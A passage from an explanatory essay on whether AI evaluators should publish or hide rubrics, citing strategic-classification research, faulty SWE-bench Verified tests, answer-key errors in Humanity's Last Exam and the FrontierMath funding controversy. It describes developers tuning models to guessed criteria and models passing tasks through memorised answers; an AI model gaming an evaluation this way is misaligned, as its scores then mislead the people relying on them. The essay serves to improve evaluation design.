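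where the base of the exponential is the usual constant 2.718. Here $\lambda = 1.5$ is the cost ratio, $\beta = 10$ is the higher rate of pay, $k = 0$ is the lower rate as a share of the higher one, and $r$ measures how much the developer dislikes risk. With $r = 0.1$, the equations become $e + 1.5d = 4$ and $e - d \approx 0.41$.

| Scheme | Improvement on the cheaper measure | Improvement on the costlier measure |
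|---|---|---|
| Known weights, 4 units per point on each | 4 | 0 |
| Coin toss, developer dislikes risk ($r = 0.1$) | 1.84 | 1.44 |
| Coin toss, developer barely minds risk ($r = 0.01$) | About 4 | 0 |

The developer's cost is about 8 units in every row, so the coin toss changes where the effort goes and hardly affects the total.

The evaluator has to compensate the developer for the extra risk from hidden weights. When $r = 0.1$, the coin toss itself adds only 0.2 units of risk cost, but measurement error matters more because the developer's pay depends on one measure instead of two. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the total risk cost is 5.2 units, compared with 1.6 when the weights are known. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the figures are 20.2 and 6.4. Hidden weights are therefore a poor choice for a small or noisy test.

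Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme does better if any of these conditions fails:

- **The developer has private information.** If the evaluator knew which measure was costlier, it could pay 1.5 times as much for that one. Offering both payment schemes and letting the developer choose doesn't work, because the developer would pick the one that pays more for its cheaper measure.
- **The developer is sufficiently averse to risk.** Otherwise it gambles on the cheaper measure.
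- **The evaluator cares enough about balance.** If a gain in accuracy can easily make up for poor clarity, there is little reason to pay for both.

The model also restricts payment to weighted sums. With a more complicated formula, such as one that gives points only for answers that are both accurate and clear, a transparent scheme could give the developer the same incentives at lower cost.

The condition about risk is the most doubtful for language models. A policy in training learns from average reward, so choosing between two sets of weights by coin toss has roughly the same effect as weighting both measures equally. The developer might dislike risk or seek it. If most of the publicity goes to whichever model comes first, a company may prefer a 50% chance of first place to guaranteed second place.

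### When people have to infer the rule

These models mostly treat preparation as a choice of where to put effort. Research on strategic classification studies how people change in response to an algorithm that judges them, such as a bank's rule for approving loans. Some of those changes are tricks, like opening extra credit cards, and others make a person a better borrower.

In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) assume that the bank hides its rule and that the changes applicants make can be real improvements. Applicants infer the rule from the scores their friends received. If none of their friends has ever had a mortgage, they can't learn from those scores how the bank treats one.

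In one of their examples, three features contribute to a borrower's true quality, with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can infer how the bank treats features 1 and 3, and the other can infer how it treats 2 and 3. If the bank scores people with the true weights and all changes are equally costly, each group's quality improves by

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9}.$$

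If the bank published the rule, everyone would work on all three features and improve by 1. Hiding the rule therefore loses 4/9 of that improvement without preventing any gaming.

The loss can also differ between groups. In simulations with credit data from Taiwan, every group improved when change was equally hard for all of them, but the gap in improvement between younger and older people was about seven times the gap between education levels. When change is harder for some groups than others, a group can get worse even if the bank chooses its rule to maximise total improvement. Bechavod and colleagues prove that this can't happen if everyone knows the rule and the bank uses the most accurate one.

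Publishing a vague description may not solve the problem. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models people who receive a noisy version of the rule they are judged by. The gaps between groups can grow without limit as the noise increases if people take that version at face value, but stay bounded if they weigh it against what they already believed.

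Wrong guesses about a hidden rule can hurt the evaluator too. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the error rate when the rule is hidden minus the error rate when it is public. If the price is positive, the evaluator would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

Suppose applicants who deserve a loan have a score of at least 50. The bank expects people to raise their scores by up to 20 points through tricks, so it sets the pass mark at 70. Deserving applicants then have to raise their scores too. If they think the mark is 69, they stop at 69 because going further takes more effort, and the bank rejects all of them. If they think it is 71, most will still pass. A one-point error can therefore reverse a large share of the decisions.

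Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 records from Prosper, a lending website, with simulated applicants who learned the rule from examples. Hiding the rule raised the classification error by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples and by about 4 when they had 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the deserving applicants who would have been approved under a public rule were rejected. One simulated applicant would have received a loan on her true details, but most of her contacts had been rejected, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was rejected too.

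Secrecy can also help the bank. The large losses arise because the bank chooses a rule suited to applicants who know it, then hides it from them. Unlike the bank, an evaluator that only gives points for each criterion met has no pass mark, so small wrong guesses about the criteria should do less damage.

Unequal information is a realistic concern for AI benchmarks. Companies that had tested many private models on Chatbot Arena knew more about what its voters liked than university teams did. Hiding a rubric from everyone may similarly favour companies that can afford more attempts to guess what it rewards.

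### Requirements that the task never stated

Some of the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified require something no one could work out from the task. The benchmark consists of 500 repairs to real Python software. The model gets a description of the problem and the existing code, but doesn't see the tests that decide whether its repair is correct.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that many faulty tasks survived this review. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers examine each one.

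| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for behaviour the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. A correct repair that uses a different name fails immediately. In another task, the original programmers fixed three problems together, and the tests check all three, although the description covers only one.

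The audit focused on tasks that were difficult for o3, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were sound, the 82 faulty ones would be 16.4% of the total. A model that solved every fair task and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room to measure real progress.

Some models could still pass the faulty tasks because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Hidden requirements like this favour the models that have memorised the most.

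An evaluator can avoid most of these faults by putting every name and format the tests require in the task description. This reveals nothing about the solution beyond what a competent programmer would need to know. The evaluator can also ask programmers who haven't seen the tests to solve the task in different ways. If the tests reject a solution that reviewers consider correct, the tests need changing.

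SWE-bench's tests were hidden from the models during evaluation but available to everyone else, so outsiders could check them. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, citing its own review. OpenAI recommends investing more in privately written benchmarks. Those should leak less, but outsiders will find it harder to spot their faults.

### Wrong answers in the key

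Outsiders also found many of the known errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in dozens of subjects. The questions are meant to be at the frontier of human knowledge (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025), so their answers are hard to check.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed mistakes while testing its agents on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It then checked the text-only questions in these subjects and estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (± 3.7 percentage points). According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify its accuracy.

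The benchmark's makers responded with their own check and revised their paper. They found a disagreement rate of 18% on a health-focused subset, or 25% by another standard. These estimates differ from FutureHouse's partly because it is hard to say what counts as an error in specialised science. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), at Alibaba, have since published HLE-Verified, a checked and revised version of the benchmark.

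If 18% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores about 82%. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers, perhaps because it has seen the key. The errors lower weak models' scores less, since those models would have missed many of the questions anyway.

FutureHouse could not have made this check if the questions and answers had been private. A private evaluator can do some of this checking itself by looking for questions where strong models from different companies agree on an answer that contradicts the key, then asking experts to investigate. But outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator to look for errors and to correct them even when that lowers a paying customer's score.

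### Who has access to a private test

FrontierMath shows why people may not trust a private benchmark even if nobody has misused it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released this set of extremely difficult mathematics problems in November 2024 and kept nearly all of them private. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed at around the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Criticism followed, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Truong and colleagues.

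In January 2025, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI was also preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The two organisations had agreed verbally that OpenAI would not use the material for training. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

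In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10%. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so this result doesn't show that the earlier score was dishonest.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. But it could have used the problems less directly, such as to choose between versions of a model, and outsiders could not check. The secrecy kept the problems from OpenAI's competitors and most independent researchers, while OpenAI, which had the most to gain from a high score, could read them. A written agreement, a record of who had opened the files, and a separate set that OpenAI had never seen would have made the December score easier to interpret.

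Similar conflicts can arise without direct funding. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and supplies training data to AI companies. Truong and colleagues warn that the tasks the company sells may resemble the ones it uses for testing, which would give its customers an advantage even if no test items leaked.

### What happens when teachers share their rubrics

Teachers have a stronger reason than evaluators to disclose criteria, because they want students to improve. Ernesto Panadero and Anders Jonsson reviewed 21 studies of rubrics in 2013 and concluded that sharing rubrics can clarify expectations, reduce anxiety and help students plan and check their work. In a later review of the arguments against rubrics, they found that critics often relied on little empirical evidence.

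A 2023 meta-analysis by Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues estimated that rubrics improved academic performance by about 0.45 standard deviations on average. This suggests that hiding a rubric can deprive students of useful guidance. But some of the gain may be score inflation when teachers or researchers grade the work with the same rubric that students received.

Harry Torrance raised a related worry in 2007, after studying colleges and workplace training in England. Clear criteria and detailed coaching helped more students succeed, but he argued that "criteria compliance" could replace learning. Tutors could help students so much with each requirement that meeting them all showed little about what the students had learned.

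Both views can be right, depending on what the criteria ask for. A student who knows that an essay must "weigh the strongest evidence against its argument" still has to find that evidence and understand it. A criterion such as "includes a counterargument" is easier to meet by following a formula. The headache rubric's criteria on the dose limit and on seeing a doctor differ in the same way.

Teachers can also share a rubric and keep the exam questions secret, so that students have to apply the criteria to something new. For language models, this protects only criteria that call for a different response to each question.

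### Publishing the design and hiding the content

Truong and colleagues propose a similar division for AI benchmarks, with a public design and private content. The private part would include scoring thresholds, and the evaluator would replace or rotate the items.

They draw partly on the SAT, a test for applicants to American universities. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outside experts also review the test.

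This is good evidence that a test can be useful even when its design is public, but weaker evidence that publication doesn't inflate scores. If preparation raised everyone's score by 50 points, the scores would predict grades just as well, because the students' ranking wouldn't change. The state tests in Texas and New York also used new questions each year, but teachers could still prepare for what kept recurring.

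The other main example is the face-recognition test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies submit their software, and NIST runs all of it on the same private images. It publishes its procedures and results, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups. NIST is a government body with no competing product, which avoids the kind of conflict that arose over FrontierMath.

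Publishing the criterion for NIST's face recognition tests does little harm. Everyone already knows that the software must decide whether two photographs show the same person, and knowing this doesn't help a company build software that can do it. NIST runs the companies' software itself, so it doesn't have to send them the test images. Evaluators of commercial language models could keep their test material from developers in the same way only if developers let them run the models on protected machines.

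The proposal is harder to apply to rubrics. Truong and colleagues count the rule for matching answers to the key as private content, but they also list scoring criteria among the things a transparent design should include. This inconsistency hardly matters for a multiple-choice test, but for a rubric it leaves open the most important decision, which is whether the evaluator should publish the criteria.

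Publishing the full list of criteria would let a developer train on them directly, but even a description of what the evaluation measures helps a model guess some of them. If an evaluator says that a medical benchmark measures "accuracy, safety and appropriate referral", a developer can easily write a rubric that rewards advice about seeing a doctor.

Publishing a general definition probably reveals less than publishing sample rubrics. In the experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues, rubrics modelled on HealthBench examples raised the HealthBench-Hard score about three times as much as rubrics written without those examples. Perhaps this was partly because the rubrics modelled on the examples were better.

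### Deciding what to publish

The table applies these lessons to each part of a rubric-based evaluation whose score matters enough for developers to prepare for it.

| Part | Publish | Keep private while in use |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | A full definition, including what the test doesn't cover | Nothing |
| Requirements such as names, formats and length limits | All of them, in the task itself | Nothing |
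| Items and answer keys | Retired ones, with a record of corrections | Current ones |
| Criteria | The broad qualities they assess | Exact wording and how often each type appears |
| Weights and thresholds | How the evaluator sets them and why | Exact values, if knowing them would encourage neglect |
| Judge | How often it agrees with experts, by subject | Its identity and instructions, if developers could exploit them |
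| Validity evidence | Audit results, known error rates and the number of versions tested | Details that would identify current items |
| Funding and access | Who paid, who saw what and when | Nothing |

Independent reviewers should see the hidden parts of the evaluation before anyone relies on the scores. They can check the answer key, look for requirements that the task doesn't state and confirm that the published description is accurate. The developer whose model is being tested shouldn't choose the reviewers. The public still has to trust someone, but it no longer has to rely on the evaluator alone.

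The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer key before testing starts, which is a short code calculated from the file. An altered file would produce a different code, and the code doesn't reveal the file's contents. When the evaluator retires the key and publishes it, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the original. The fingerprint can't show that the answers are correct, or that nobody received an early copy.

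An evaluator can set a pass threshold before the test and keep it hidden, or choose one afterwards. Truong and colleagues point out that a developer can try to guess a threshold that already exists. A threshold chosen after the test can't leak beforehand, but the evaluator can set it to favour a particular model. Depositing a fixed threshold with an independent reviewer before the test prevents such favouritism, though a developer may still guess it.

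Before publishing a description of an evaluation's design, an evaluator can measure how much the description reveals about the hidden criteria. It could ask one group of experts to write the rubric they expect after reading only the tasks, and another group to do so after also reading the description. If the first group matches 40% of the hidden criteria and the second matches 45%, the description reveals little. If the second group matches 80% instead, the evaluator should make the description less specific or assume that developers know most of the rubric. Repeating the exercise with language models would be cheap, provided they run on machines where no developer can record the hidden criteria.

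Retired rubrics are harder to publish safely. Outsiders need them to find errors like those in Humanity's Last Exam, but developers can train models on them, and the models can learn the style of the next set. Waiting a year to publish them gives the evaluator time to write new rubrics, and using different writers should make the new ones less predictable. If training a model on the retired rubrics raises its score on the new ones, but physicians who haven't seen either set don't think its answers have improved, the new rubrics are still too similar to the old.
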